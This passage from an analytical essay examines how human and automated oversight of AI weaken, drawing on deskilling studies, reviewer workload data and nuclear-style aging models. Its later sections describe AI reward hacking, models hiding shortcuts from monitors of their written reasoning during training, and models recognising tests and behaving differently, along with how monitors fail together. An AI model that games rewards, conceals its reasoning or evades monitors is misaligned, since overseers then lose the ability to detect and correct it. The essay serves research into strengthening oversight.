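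A government or a company's board could set a limit on such a measure and act when the company crosses it. But nobody can convert a ratio of 0.13 into accidents per year, multiply it by a failure probability, or compare it with a core damage frequency. The nuclear method doesn't work for harm of this kind, and its replacement is closer to an economic indicator.

### People as the last barrier

*Artificial Intelligence and Major Accident Risk* (Ringstad, Fernandes and Ludvigsen, 2025), written by three people who work on safety at the Norwegian oil company Equinor, criticizes AI safety plans for an "over-reliance on humans/users/operators as the ultimate barrier". This reliance assumes that human oversight is possible and feasible. A precise forecast of reviewers' decline could make the problem worse by giving a company false confidence in their oversight.

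A barrier model can also reveal the problem. In the invented software company, the reviewer's decline added 0.6 losses a year. If the automated check missed one bad change in a hundred instead of one in ten, the same decline would add only 0.06, assuming the check and the reviewer fail independently. A manager who sees these figures has good reason to improve the check instead of relying on the reviewer.

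Ringstad and colleagues keep the barriers in Equinor's bowtie diagrams and add AI, either as a barrier itself or as an aid to the people who operate one. They list deskilling among the risks and warn that some AI systems, unlike conventional software, can change after a company has approved them, so the company needs to keep testing them for as long as it uses them. Their criticism is mostly about how much to rely on people.

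A more basic question is whether people can oversee AI at all. Manheim and Homewood point out that control requires a known system and enough feedback from it, and that an AI system's context and range of action may be too open-ended to meet those conditions. They want organizations to ask, for each use of AI, whether meaningful supervision is possible.

If reviewers can't tell good work from bad even when they are well trained and rested, there is no decline to model. They will do no better than chance whether they are fresh or exhausted, and refresher training can't restore a skill they never had. A company can check for this before it builds any model by giving well-trained, rested reviewers a set of cases with known errors. If their d′, a measure of how well they distinguish good work from bad, is close to zero, the company needs a different safeguard.

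## Does oversight weaken with use, and can the rate be measured?

Reviewers who can tell good work from bad when trained and rested may still lose that ability or stop using it. An aging model depends on how fast this happens, and so does a skill floor when retraining is slow. Most published studies report only a single before-and-after difference or the direction of a change, rather than a rate. The most developed evidence is on deskilling and comes mainly from doctors and pilots.

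### Colonoscopy on days without AI

During a colonoscopy, a doctor moves a camera through the colon and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one. Many hospitals now use AI systems that mark suspicious spots on the screen, and in randomized trials these systems have generally raised the detection rate.

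Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, examined how doctors who use AI perform without it. Four Polish centers introduced the AI in late 2021, and it then switched on or off automatically depending on the day. The researchers compared unaided colonoscopies from about three months before and about three months after the introduction, leaving out the first 100 procedures at each center. Doctors found adenomas in 28.4 percent of the 795 earlier colonoscopies and 22.4 percent of the 648 later ones. The 95 percent confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

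If the same number of patients had adenomas in both periods, the doctors identified about a fifth fewer of those patients in the second. That loss is large, but it doesn't establish a rate of decline, because the drop could have happened in the first week or built up over three months. An analyst who assumed a steady loss of six percentage points a quarter would predict that these doctors would find no adenomas after 14 months.

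The doctors' workload also rose. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program on January 1, 2022, and the centers used the freed capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. They performed 1,382 of the study's colonoscopies after AI was introduced, 74 percent more than before. Budzyń and colleagues list this increase as a possible confounder, and they had no data on how long the doctors spent inspecting each colon. The best-known evidence of deskilling may therefore partly reflect rushed examinations.

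Detection was also low when the doctors had AI. They found adenomas in 25.3 percent of those patients, compared with 28.4 percent before anyone had the system, although this difference could be chance. A randomized trial of the same device had found a relative improvement of about 20 percent, which would have brought these doctors to about 34 percent. The cause seems to have lowered detection both with and without AI. Haste or a different mix of patients would do this. A loss of skill could too, because the AI only marks what the camera shows, and the doctor still has to steer the camera.

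The two centers with the highest initial detection rates had the largest drops. Extreme results tend to move back toward the average by chance, which could explain the difference between centers but not the overall decline. In *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a commentary for the American College of Gastroenterology, Zhou (2025) was more concerned that the patients before and after might have differed in ways the researchers couldn't adjust for.

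In a letter, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) proposed a different reading, "skill reallocation", in which doctors who trust the AI to spot polyps may put their effort into other parts of the job, such as exposing hidden areas of the colon. They argue that this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. The doctors found as many advanced adenomas per colonoscopy as before (0.063, compared with 0.062), which fits this reading. But advanced adenomas are so rare that the study couldn't have ruled out a change of nearly half in either direction. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń and colleagues called their study "hypothesis-generating".

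### Following the same doctors for longer

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was removed. The doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies between 2021 and 2025. The researchers counted colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters, rather than counting adenomas. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study.

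The six experienced doctors found such polyps in 28.3 percent of colonoscopies before AI, 26.7 percent with it, and 27.2 percent after its removal. The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9 to 39.5 percent with AI, then fell to 36.3 percent after its removal. Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change in unaided skill in either group.

The less experienced doctors' 4.4-point gain is misleading. The three with the lowest detection rates in the first phase performed only 56 of the group's 476 colonoscopies in the last phase, so the average came to depend mostly on the better performers. After the researchers adjusted for differences among the doctors and among the patients, the gain nearly disappeared. These doctors also had about 17 more months of experience by the last phase, which could have hidden some loss.

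The Norwegian result for experienced doctors contradicts the Polish one less clearly than it seems to. An odds ratio below 1 means detection became less likely. The Polish estimate was 0.69 (confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89), and the Norwegian estimate for experienced doctors was 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12). A true value of 0.8 falls within both intervals, and would have lowered the Norwegian doctors' detection from 28.3 to about 24 percent.

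The Polish doctors were also still using AI on other days when they were measured, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may fade after the AI is gone. If so, the doctors could have developed a habit of waiting for the AI's signal, which ended when the signal did. They could also have lost skill and regained it through practice, since most performed dozens or hundreds of unaided colonoscopies in the last phase. Or the experienced doctors may have lost little in the first place because they paid little attention to the AI, which hadn't improved their results.

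*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) tracked detection at a single center for three years. The center had AI in half its examination rooms, so doctors worked both with and without it. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), the analysis covered 53 doctors and 4,712 colonoscopies. Unaided detection did not decline. It kept improving among doctors who had started with high detection rates and stayed about the same among the others. In *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), Okumura suggests that doctors may have learned from the AI, but warns that its direct effect is hard to separate from learning because they used it throughout the study.

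Doctors who train with AI from the beginning might also learn more. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared three doctors trained with AI to three trained without it. In their first 1,000 unaided colonoscopies each, the AI-trained doctors found adenomas in 35.5 percent of patients and the others in 30.3 percent. The AI-trained doctors also took about a minute longer to inspect the colon, perhaps because frequent alerts had taught them to look carefully. The difference in detection is statistically clear across 6,000 patients, but with only three doctors in each group, it could easily be due to differences between the individual doctors rather than their training.

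| Study | Doctors | Comparison | Detection without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues | 19 experienced | Before AI, and while using it on other days | 28.4% → 22.4% |
| Pedersen and colleagues | 6 experienced | Before AI, and after its removal | 28.3% → 27.2% |
| Pedersen and colleagues | 7 less experienced | Before AI, and after its removal | 31.9% → 36.3% (no clear change after adjustment) |
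| Okumura and colleagues | 53 of mixed ability | Three years of working with and without AI | No decline |
| Orzeszko and colleagues | 6 newly trained | Trained without AI, and trained with it | 30.3% and 35.5% |

In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) classes the evidence that doctors lose unaided skill as a "signal", meaning that it rests on a single study or on designs open to confounding. That classification seems right. An employer can't derive an aging factor from the colonoscopy studies, and three of the four found either no decline or better unaided performance. The studies do make the version of the aging model in which every month with an AI tool permanently removes some skill less plausible.

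### Pilots and programmers

The evidence from aviation is older and more informative about practice. Gan and Gan describe three studies of airline pilots. In *The retention of manual flying skills in the automated cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues found that pilots who relied on automation kept their hand control of the airplane better than the thinking skills that manual flight requires. In *Flying the needles* (2016), Haslbeck and Hoermann tested 126 randomly selected pilots on a manual precision approach. Recent practice predicted their performance better than total flight experience or time since flight school did. Ebbatson, Harris and colleagues (2010) also found that pilots' manual handling was related to their recent flying.

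These findings fit the idea of effective age and suggest that practice helps. But testing different pilots on one occasion doesn't show how fast any of them declined, or whether more practice would have restored their skill. Pilots who fly well by hand may also choose to do it more often.

Airlines could have tracked the same pilots over the years, but the US regulator lacked the records to do this. The government's 2016 audit also found that the regulator had no process to ensure that pilots who used automation stayed proficient at flying without it. Nobody can calculate how much skill pilots lose per month without practice if their practice isn't recorded.

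It is also uncertain how well these results apply to people who check software or loan decisions. Vu, Haase and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* that research on automation has mostly covered physical control tasks, often in emergencies, and question how far it applies to office work. Reviewers could lose their skills faster than people who do physical tasks, because reviewing is almost entirely mental. Gan and Gan cite a 1998 analysis by Arthur and colleagues which found that people lose unused cognitive skills faster than physical ones.

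In the experiment closest to AI oversight, Shen and Tamkin's *How AI impacts skill formation* (2026), people learned an unfamiliar programming library with or without AI help. According to Gan and Gan, the help could affect how much they learned, depending on how they used it. This is evidence about newcomers' starting miss rate, not about how fast trained reviewers decline. It also suggests that two companies with the same tool could get different results. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*, which combines five randomized trials with 3,158 patients, identifies unaided performance after training with AI as the priority for further research.

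### Attention and deference

The best figures on how attention fades in people who supervise AI agents come from Anthropic's trial with paid testers. The share of planted dangerous commands that the testers blocked fell from about 17 to 5 percent after fifty or more prompts. This is nearly a rate, because it relates the decline to a measured amount of use.

Two points can't show the shape of the curve. If the share of dangerous commands that testers block falls in a straight line, it reaches zero after about 70 prompts. If it falls by a constant percentage with each prompt, it is still about 1.5 percent after 100. The people who reach fifty prompts may also differ from those who stop earlier, perhaps because careful testers work more slowly. A decline within a session also can't show whether testers recover after a break, which an employer needs to know to schedule one.

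Habits also change over longer periods. The experienced Claude Code users who interrupted the agent more often may have been better at noticing problems, or their longer runs may just have contained more of them. We can't tell which from approval and interruption counts without also knowing how many harmful actions the users missed.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a position paper by Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi, takes the strongest view of this decline, that "oversight degrades the overseer". It argues that agents produce more information than people can follow, repeatedly ask for approval, and leave little occasion for critical thought. It cites research in which experienced developers trusted an agent's plan to match what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. The paper also warns of a feedback loop, because developers often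 train AI systems on human feedback, and careless approvals could teach a system the wrong lesson. The paper gives good reasons to expect a decline but doesn't measure its rate.

Research on automation bias mostly measures how AI affects people's performance on a task, not whether their oversight weakens with use. Sánchez reviewed experiments in which doctors' accuracy fell sharply when the AI made a wrong suggestion or missed a cancer. Even physicians trained in how AI works followed its wrong advice. Merely expecting help may have a similar effect: Budzyń and colleagues cite a mammography study in which readers detected less when they expected AI support. They also cite a colonoscopy study in which doctors moved their eyes less when they had AI support.

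These experiments compare conditions, such as right and wrong advice, but don't follow the same people over months. A reviewer might defer to the AI just as much on the first day as in the third year. In that case, automation bias would raise the starting miss rate, and including it in the aging factor as well would count it twice.

People don't always defer to AI. In a trial of open-ended diagnosis that Sánchez describes, physicians with access to the language model GPT-4 scored 76 percent and those without it scored 74 percent, although the model alone scored 92 percent. The physicians seem to have ignored a good deal of sound advice. An employer therefore can't assume whether people will rely on AI too much or too little, or by how much.

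### More work for each reviewer

Cost pressure is easiest to see in the amount of work each person has to check. Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that its model Claude wrote over 90 percent of the company's code contributions in September. Daily code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level. If a colleague needed half an hour to review one engineer's daily output in 2024, the same review would now take more than 22 hours at the same pace. People must now be reading much of the code faster or not at all, unless the company has many more reviewers per engineer.

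That is a growth rate for the load, but not for missed errors, because automated checks and better code may make up for some of the lost reading. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (Farrag, 2026) cites wider data, from more than 10,000 software developers, in which AI adoption came with 98 percent more accepted code changes and 91 percent more review time. If the second figure is total time, reviewers spent about 4 percent less on each change. If it is time per change, total review time nearly quadrupled. Either way, these figures also don't show whether reviewers caught more errors or fewer.

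Averages can hide a shortage in one role. Gan and Gan looked at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, where submissions rose by 59.8 percent between 2024 and 2025. The number of reviewers more than doubled, partly because of a new rule on reciprocal reviewing, so each reviewer had at least a fifth fewer papers on average. But the number of area chairs, who weigh the reviews and help decide, rose by only 31.9 percent, so their load grew from 11.6 to 14.1 papers each. A company could likewise hire many people to read code and still overload the few who can decide whether a risky change should go ahead.

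AI can reduce the workload of human checkers without weakening the check as a whole. In a Swedish mammography trial with 105,934 participants, also in Sánchez's review, AI support reduced the screen-reading workload by 44 percent, and cancer detection was 6.4 per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 with standard reading. Cancers that surfaced between screening rounds were no more common than with standard reading. The trial measured the readers and the AI together, so it doesn't show how well those readers would now do alone.

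Companies also have reasons to preserve skill. *Managing the human fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) models a firm that gives up some current output to keep its workers engaged, because engagement builds the skill they will need when the AI fails. It treats the AI's capability and reliability separately. Workers' skill is useful only when the AI fails, so a more capable AI doesn't by itself make that skill less valuable, whereas in Gan and Gan's model it can. Bauer (2026) adds a commercial reason, which is that skill and legal liability together can show customers that an expert is competent.

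These models explain why a firm might invest more or less in its reviewers, but they don't measure what firms do. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* says that organizational drift from over-reliance on AI could weaken safety defenses, leaving gaps that a later model could exploit. The external reviewers identified this path through brainstorming, so it also describes how oversight could weaken without measuring how fast.

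Overload is probably the easiest of the three causes to reverse, because a company can slow the flow of work or add qualified people, and neither requires anyone to relearn a skill. But if reviewers have skimmed for two years, more time may not restore the skills they have forgotten.

### A study that would measure the rate

Asking reviewers whether they have gotten worse at reviewing won't measure the rate of decline. Farrag cites a 2025 trial in which 16 experienced programmers expected AI to make them 24 percent faster. AI made them 19 percent slower, and they still believed afterward that it had sped them up. A useful study has to test people on work with known errors and separate the tool's effect from everything else that changes.

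Gan and Gan propose a rollout that would test whether oversight weakens with use and measure how fast. Teams would receive a checking tool in random order, which statisticians call a stepped-wedge design, and take repeated tests without it. Teams still waiting for the tool show what would have happened without it, such as the effect of a sudden rise in workload like the one in Poland.

This example, with invented numbers, shows what the design adds. Group A gets the tool at the start, group B after two quarters, and group C after four. All three groups begin with a miss rate of 10 percent, and staff cuts raise it by 1 percentage point a quarter. The tool either raises the miss rate by 3 points for every quarter of use, or raises it by 6 points soon after its introduction and no further. The table gives the share of errors missed in tests without the tool. Group C takes its last test just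 before receiving the tool.

| Time of test | Group A, steady loss | Group A, single drop | Group B, either effect | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| After two quarters | 18% | 18% | 12% | 12% |
| After four quarters | 26% | 20% | 20% | 14% |

A before-and-after study of group A that stopped after two quarters would show an 8-point rise in the miss rate. It would wrongly attribute to the tool the 2 points caused by staff cuts, and its results couldn't distinguish a steady loss from a single drop. Comparing group A with group C removes the effect of the cuts. Comparing group A with group B after four quarters shows whether the loss continues. If the loss is steady, group A misses 26 percent and group B misses 20 percent. If there was a single drop, both miss 20 percent.

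The company would need about 770 seeded errors per group in the last test, or about 19 for each of 40 reviewers, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference with the usual 5 percent false-alarm rate. It would need more in practice because teams differ from one another. Gan and Gan also advise randomizing groups of teams that work closely together, since people without the tool might otherwise pick up habits from those who already have it.

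The company would have to record each reviewer's workload and unaided practice throughout. Otherwise it could learn that misses rise by 3 points a quarter, but not whether the cause was less practice, more work or misplaced trust in the tool.

To test whether the loss reverses, the company could switch the tool off for a random half of group A after the last test, then test them again the next day and a month later. If their miss rate fell by the next day, they had probably been waiting for the tool's signals. If it fell only after a month of unaided work, practice had probably restored their skill. The company could also give a refresher to some of those who kept the tool and compare the results, which would provide a first estimate of a refresher's effectiveness (ε).

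The study can measure a decline only while some teams are willing to wait for the tool. Measuring the rate in the third year of use would require a comparison group that goes without the tool for three years, and the tool would change during that time. Few software companies could now find such a group, and a company where AI writes nine-tenths of the code may be unable to form one.

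## Do human and automated checks weaken together?

A decline in human review matters less if an automated check catches the errors that reviewers miss. A company whose reviewers can't keep up with AI-written code can add such a check, but it protects the company only as long as it doesn't miss the same errors as the reviewers or get worse at the same time as they do.

### Two checks that each miss one error in ten

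Suppose a reviewer and an automated check both examine every change, and an error causes harm only if both miss it. At first, each misses 10 percent of serious errors. If they fail independently, 1 percent of serious errors (0.10 × 0.10) get past both. Over several years, the reviewer's miss rate rises to 24 percent, as it did for the invented team with yearly refreshers, and the automated check's rises to 30 percent.

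| What has declined | Errors that both miss | Rise (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1.0% | – |
| The reviewer only | 2.4% | 1.4 |
| The automated check only | 3.0% | 2.0 |
| Both | 7.2% | 6.2 |

Taken separately, the two declines account for only 3.4 points. The other 2.8 points come from multiplying the declines (0.14 × 0.20), as with the two service-water valves. A company could easily miss those 2.8 points if one team trains the reviewers and another maintains the automated check. Each team might report a small, accurate figure for its own decline, and nobody would calculate the product.

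Independence is also an optimistic assumption. Suppose the automated check always misses a fifth of the errors that the reviewer misses, and misses 30 percent of all other errors. The share that gets past both is then

0.24 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.30) ≈ 0.106

or about 10.6 percent. (The shared errors raise the check's overall miss rate to 33 percent. If it stayed at 30 percent, the result would be 9.9 percent.) With the same overlap, 2.8 percent of errors would have gotten past both checks even at the start, instead of 1 percent.

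The overlap can also change which check the company should repair first. If the checks are independent, restoring the automated check to its original condition cuts the joint miss rate to 2.4 percent, compared with 3.0 percent for restoring the reviewer through retraining. If the checks share errors and the overlap remains a fifth of the reviewer's misses, restoring the reviewer lowers the joint miss rate more, to 4.4 percent, compared with 6.7 percent for restoring the automated check.

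Some arrangements that look like two layers give less protection than either layer alone. OpenAI described its monitoring of internal coding agents in March 2026, according to miclchen's *Best Practices for Mitigating AI Loss-of-Control Risk*. An AI monitor covers about 99.9 percent of the agents' traffic and reviews each session within 30 minutes of its end, but people see only the interactions it flags. Unless somebody also reads the code, no person sees an error that the monitor misses. With the invented miss rate of 10 percent for each check, 19 percent of errors would get through at first (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.10), and 47 percent would after both checks decline. Adding the increases caused by each decline alone would slightly overstate the total increase here, so an analyst needs to know how the checks connect before deciding how to combine the effects of their declines.

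### How automated oversight can weaken

The automated check's decline to 30 percent is invented, but researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, expect real automated oversight to weaken. In May 2026 the institute published *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), which is based on a literature review and interviews with 25 experts from AI companies, government, nonprofits and universities. The researchers examined how people audit AI models before release, monitor them in use and investigate incidents, and concluded that these methods depend on features of today's models that are likely to disappear unless developers act to preserve them.

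Written reasoning is one such feature. Many models work through a problem in ordinary text before they act, so a person or another AI system can check the text for signs of trouble. Taylor and colleagues identified more than twenty ways this and other sources of evidence could get worse. For example, models could recognize tests and behave differently in them, or start to store memories in a form that people can't read. According to UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, the first problem is already visible. Methods that examine a model's internal computations might eventually help, but Taylor and colleagues don't consider them mature enough to make up for losses elsewhere.

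They rated each problem's likelihood on a standard probability scale. "Likely" means a 55 to 75 percent chance that the problem reaches the listed severity before AI research is fully automatic. Severity runs from low to extremely high, and the top rating means the problem would substantially compromise a source of evidence and leave no clear fallback. The ratings are expert judgments, like many of the nuclear aging rates. Because the ratings refer to a milestone with no fixed date, an analyst can't turn them into a yearly rise in an automated check's miss rate.

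The overall forecast also depends on whether the problems share causes. If twenty independent problems each had a 10 percent chance of occurring, the chance of at least one would be 88 percent. If one change in how companies train models would cause all twenty, that chance would be only 10 percent, but all twenty would occur together. UK AISI warns that the pressures "could compound". In a post introducing the study, Taylor asks researchers to find out which monitoring methods are likely to fail or degrade together.

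Experts disagree about whether models will move their reasoning out of readable text, whether tests that tempt a model to misbehave reveal how it would behave in real use, and whether training a model to be honest would still work outside the training environment. The most important disagreement for layered oversight is over whether watching a model's actions, with the power to block or reverse them, would be enough to prevent harm. If so, a company could lose the ability to read a model's reasoning and still have a working check.

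Taylor's personal view is that present oversight is "pretty decent" and that people can usually catch deliberate misbehavior by AI systems. The study therefore forecasts a decline from a fairly good starting point and doesn't show how far automated checks have already declined. UK AISI adds that some loss of oversight could go unnoticed because developers don't routinely track the features it depends on. Taylor and colleagues want developers to name the features behind each safety claim and forecast whether they will last, so that safety arguments don't "silently expire". A safety argument that relies on two checks would need such a forecast for both.

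### Training that hid shortcuts

Google measured one decline of this kind by analyzing a small training run to estimate what happens when training puts direct pressure on a model's written reasoning. It looked at reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing the task as intended. The figures below come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

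| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions | Up 26% |
| Words about shortcuts in its reasoning | Down 61% |
| Share of shortcuts taken without mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

If signs of shortcuts in the solutions rise in proportion to the number of shortcuts, there were 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start. The number that the reasoning didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46. Anyone who only searched the reasoning for telltale words would have reported a large improvement.

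In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. Google took this as evidence that direct pressure on the reasoning caused the drop in the affected run. That run wasn't part of any production model. It shows that training can weaken this kind of monitoring, but one run isn't enough to tell how often that happens.

In nuclear terms, this training was maintenance that damaged the equipment, as if a technician had responded to a high pressure reading by adjusting the gauge. The usual measure of maintenance effectiveness, ε, can't describe this because its lowest value, 0, means only that maintenance achieved nothing. The four-state model of Vesely and Rezos comes closer, since it includes maintenance that leaves a component degraded or broken. But a broken valve would normally fail its next test, whereas this training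 made the results of the obvious test look better.

Google could detect the problem because it also examined the solutions. Taylor and colleagues recommend keeping the most informative and fragile sources of evidence out of training, so that developers can use them as independent checks. This would help human reviewers too. If a reviewer and an automated monitor both rely on the written reasoning, both will miss any shortcuts the reasoning leaves out, whereas a reviewer who reads the code has a chance of finding them.

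### What the two checks have in common

Checks that share no tools or staff can still miss the same errors, because some errors are hard for everyone to catch. Suppose two checks each miss 2 percent of easy errors and 18 percent of hard ones, and half of all errors are hard. Each check misses 10 percent overall. If their misses are independent within each group, 1.6 percent of errors get past both, compared with the 1 percent expected from multiplying their overall miss rates.

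Shared AI tools can add to this overlap. According to *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, using a different vendor doesn't guarantee an independent automated check, because the vendors may have trained their models on much of the same public code. It describes an experiment by Ron, Baudry and Monperrus in which AI coding agents wrote 48 programs to the same specification. Many failed on the same inputs, especially where the specification was hard or ambiguous. Taking a majority vote among groups of three programs reduced the average number of failures from about 387 to 131, so variety helped, though the programs were far from independent.

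A reviewer who uses the same tools as the author may also adopt their assumptions. Suppose the reviewer accepts the automated check's verdict on half the changes and reads the rest independently. If each check misses 10 percent on its own, the joint miss rate is

0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.055

or 5.5 percent. The reviewer still misses 10 percent overall, so a test of the reviewer's miss rate alone would find nothing wrong.

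Budget cuts and deadlines can weaken both checks at once. A manager who has to cut a shared oversight budget might postpone the reviewers' refresher training and the automated check's retest in the same quarter. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) argues that oversight breaks down when people work too fast, lack the underlying data, or are rewarded for speed over verification. It cites reports of military officers approving AI-selected targets in as little as twenty seconds.

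Suppose product launches disrupt one week in five at a software company. In those weeks the reviewer hurries, engineers turn off the slower automated tests, and each check misses 50 percent of errors instead of 10. Each check's miss rate averages 18 percent over the year, so an analyst who multiplied the averages would expect 3.2 percent of errors to get past both. The true figure is 5.8 percent, because both checks weaken in the same weeks.

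One check can also weaken the other even if nothing else connects them. In Gan and Gan's simulation, a strong automated checker led the organization to let its human reviewers lose skill.

AI could also improve one check while weakening the other. Chan and colleagues point out that automating AI research could give researchers more time for oversight and speed up the development of better automated monitors. AI agents can also be monitored constantly, which would be neither practical nor acceptable for human employees. If the invented automated check's miss rate fell from 10 percent to 3 percent while the reviewer's rose to 24 percent, the two checks, if independent, would together miss about 0.7 percent, less than before.

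But if the automated check still missed a fifth of the errors the reviewer missed, the joint miss rate would rise from 2.8 to 5.4 percent. A better check can make up for weaker reviewers only if it also catches errors that both used to miss. Conventional software analyzers and mathematical proofs are good candidates because they don't learn what code should look like from the same examples as an AI model. But their coverage is limited, as *Builder, Defender, Breaker* explains. An analyzer finds only the kinds of error its designers planned for, and a proof can't show that the specification is correct.

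### Measuring the overlap

To measure the overlap, a company could give the same seeded errors to the reviewer and the automated check, without showing either one's verdict to the other. It would then divide the share that both miss by the product of their separate miss rates. A ratio of 1 means they fail independently, and a higher ratio means they tend to miss the same errors. In the example where a tenth of all errors get past both, the ratio is

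0.106 / (0.24 × 0.334) ≈ 1.3

The company would need about 500 seeded errors to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that overlap, with the usual 5 percent false-alarm rate. It also has to report the miss rates themselves, because the ratio in this example fell from about 2.4 as the checks declined, while the share of errors that got past both nearly quadrupled.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* proposes a similar ratio for an author and a checker. The ratio is the checker's miss rate on the author's errors divided by its miss rate on errors from other sources. If an automated check misses 36 percent of an AI agent's errors and 24 percent of errors planted by outside experts, the ratio is 1.5. The company would therefore also need to test the check on real errors by the agent, because planted errors might not expose blind spots that the agent and the check share. It should repeat the measurement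 for each kind of error and whenever either AI model changes.

An experiment could show how much of the overlap comes from reviewers following the automated check. The company would show a random half of the reviewers the check's verdict before they read each change, and have the others record their own judgment first. If the first group missed more of the problems that the check also missed, the company could hide the verdict until reviewers had recorded their judgment. To find overlap caused by deadlines or budgets, the company would need to test the human and automated checks in the same weeks, including the busiest ones, and record the workload and spending.

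An aging model can account for human and automated checks weakening together, since nuclear analysts already calculate joint effects and common-cause failures. But analysts would need to know how fast each check declines and predict how their overlap will change. Testing the checks against a minimum standard requires much less information, so the evidence favors that approach, provided the company sets the minimum for the two checks together. Separate limits aren't enough because, if the reviewer may miss up to 25 percent of errors and the automated check up to 30 percent, the share that both miss could be anywhere from zero to 25 percent.

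The evidence also partly supports the objection to treating reviewers as components. A budget cut or a shared AI tool can make two checks fail together without changing how either scores on an ordinary day. Testing the checks together under normal deadlines would catch some of these joint failures, but only for the tools and working conditions tested.

The company could also test reviewers only on errors that the automated check has already missed. In the example with shared errors, reviewers miss 24 percent of all errors but 32 percent of these, and the event tree should use the second figure. The better the automated check is, the more errors the company must plant for this test. To get 100 that the check misses, it would need to plant about 850 while both checks are at their best, but only about 300 after both have declined.
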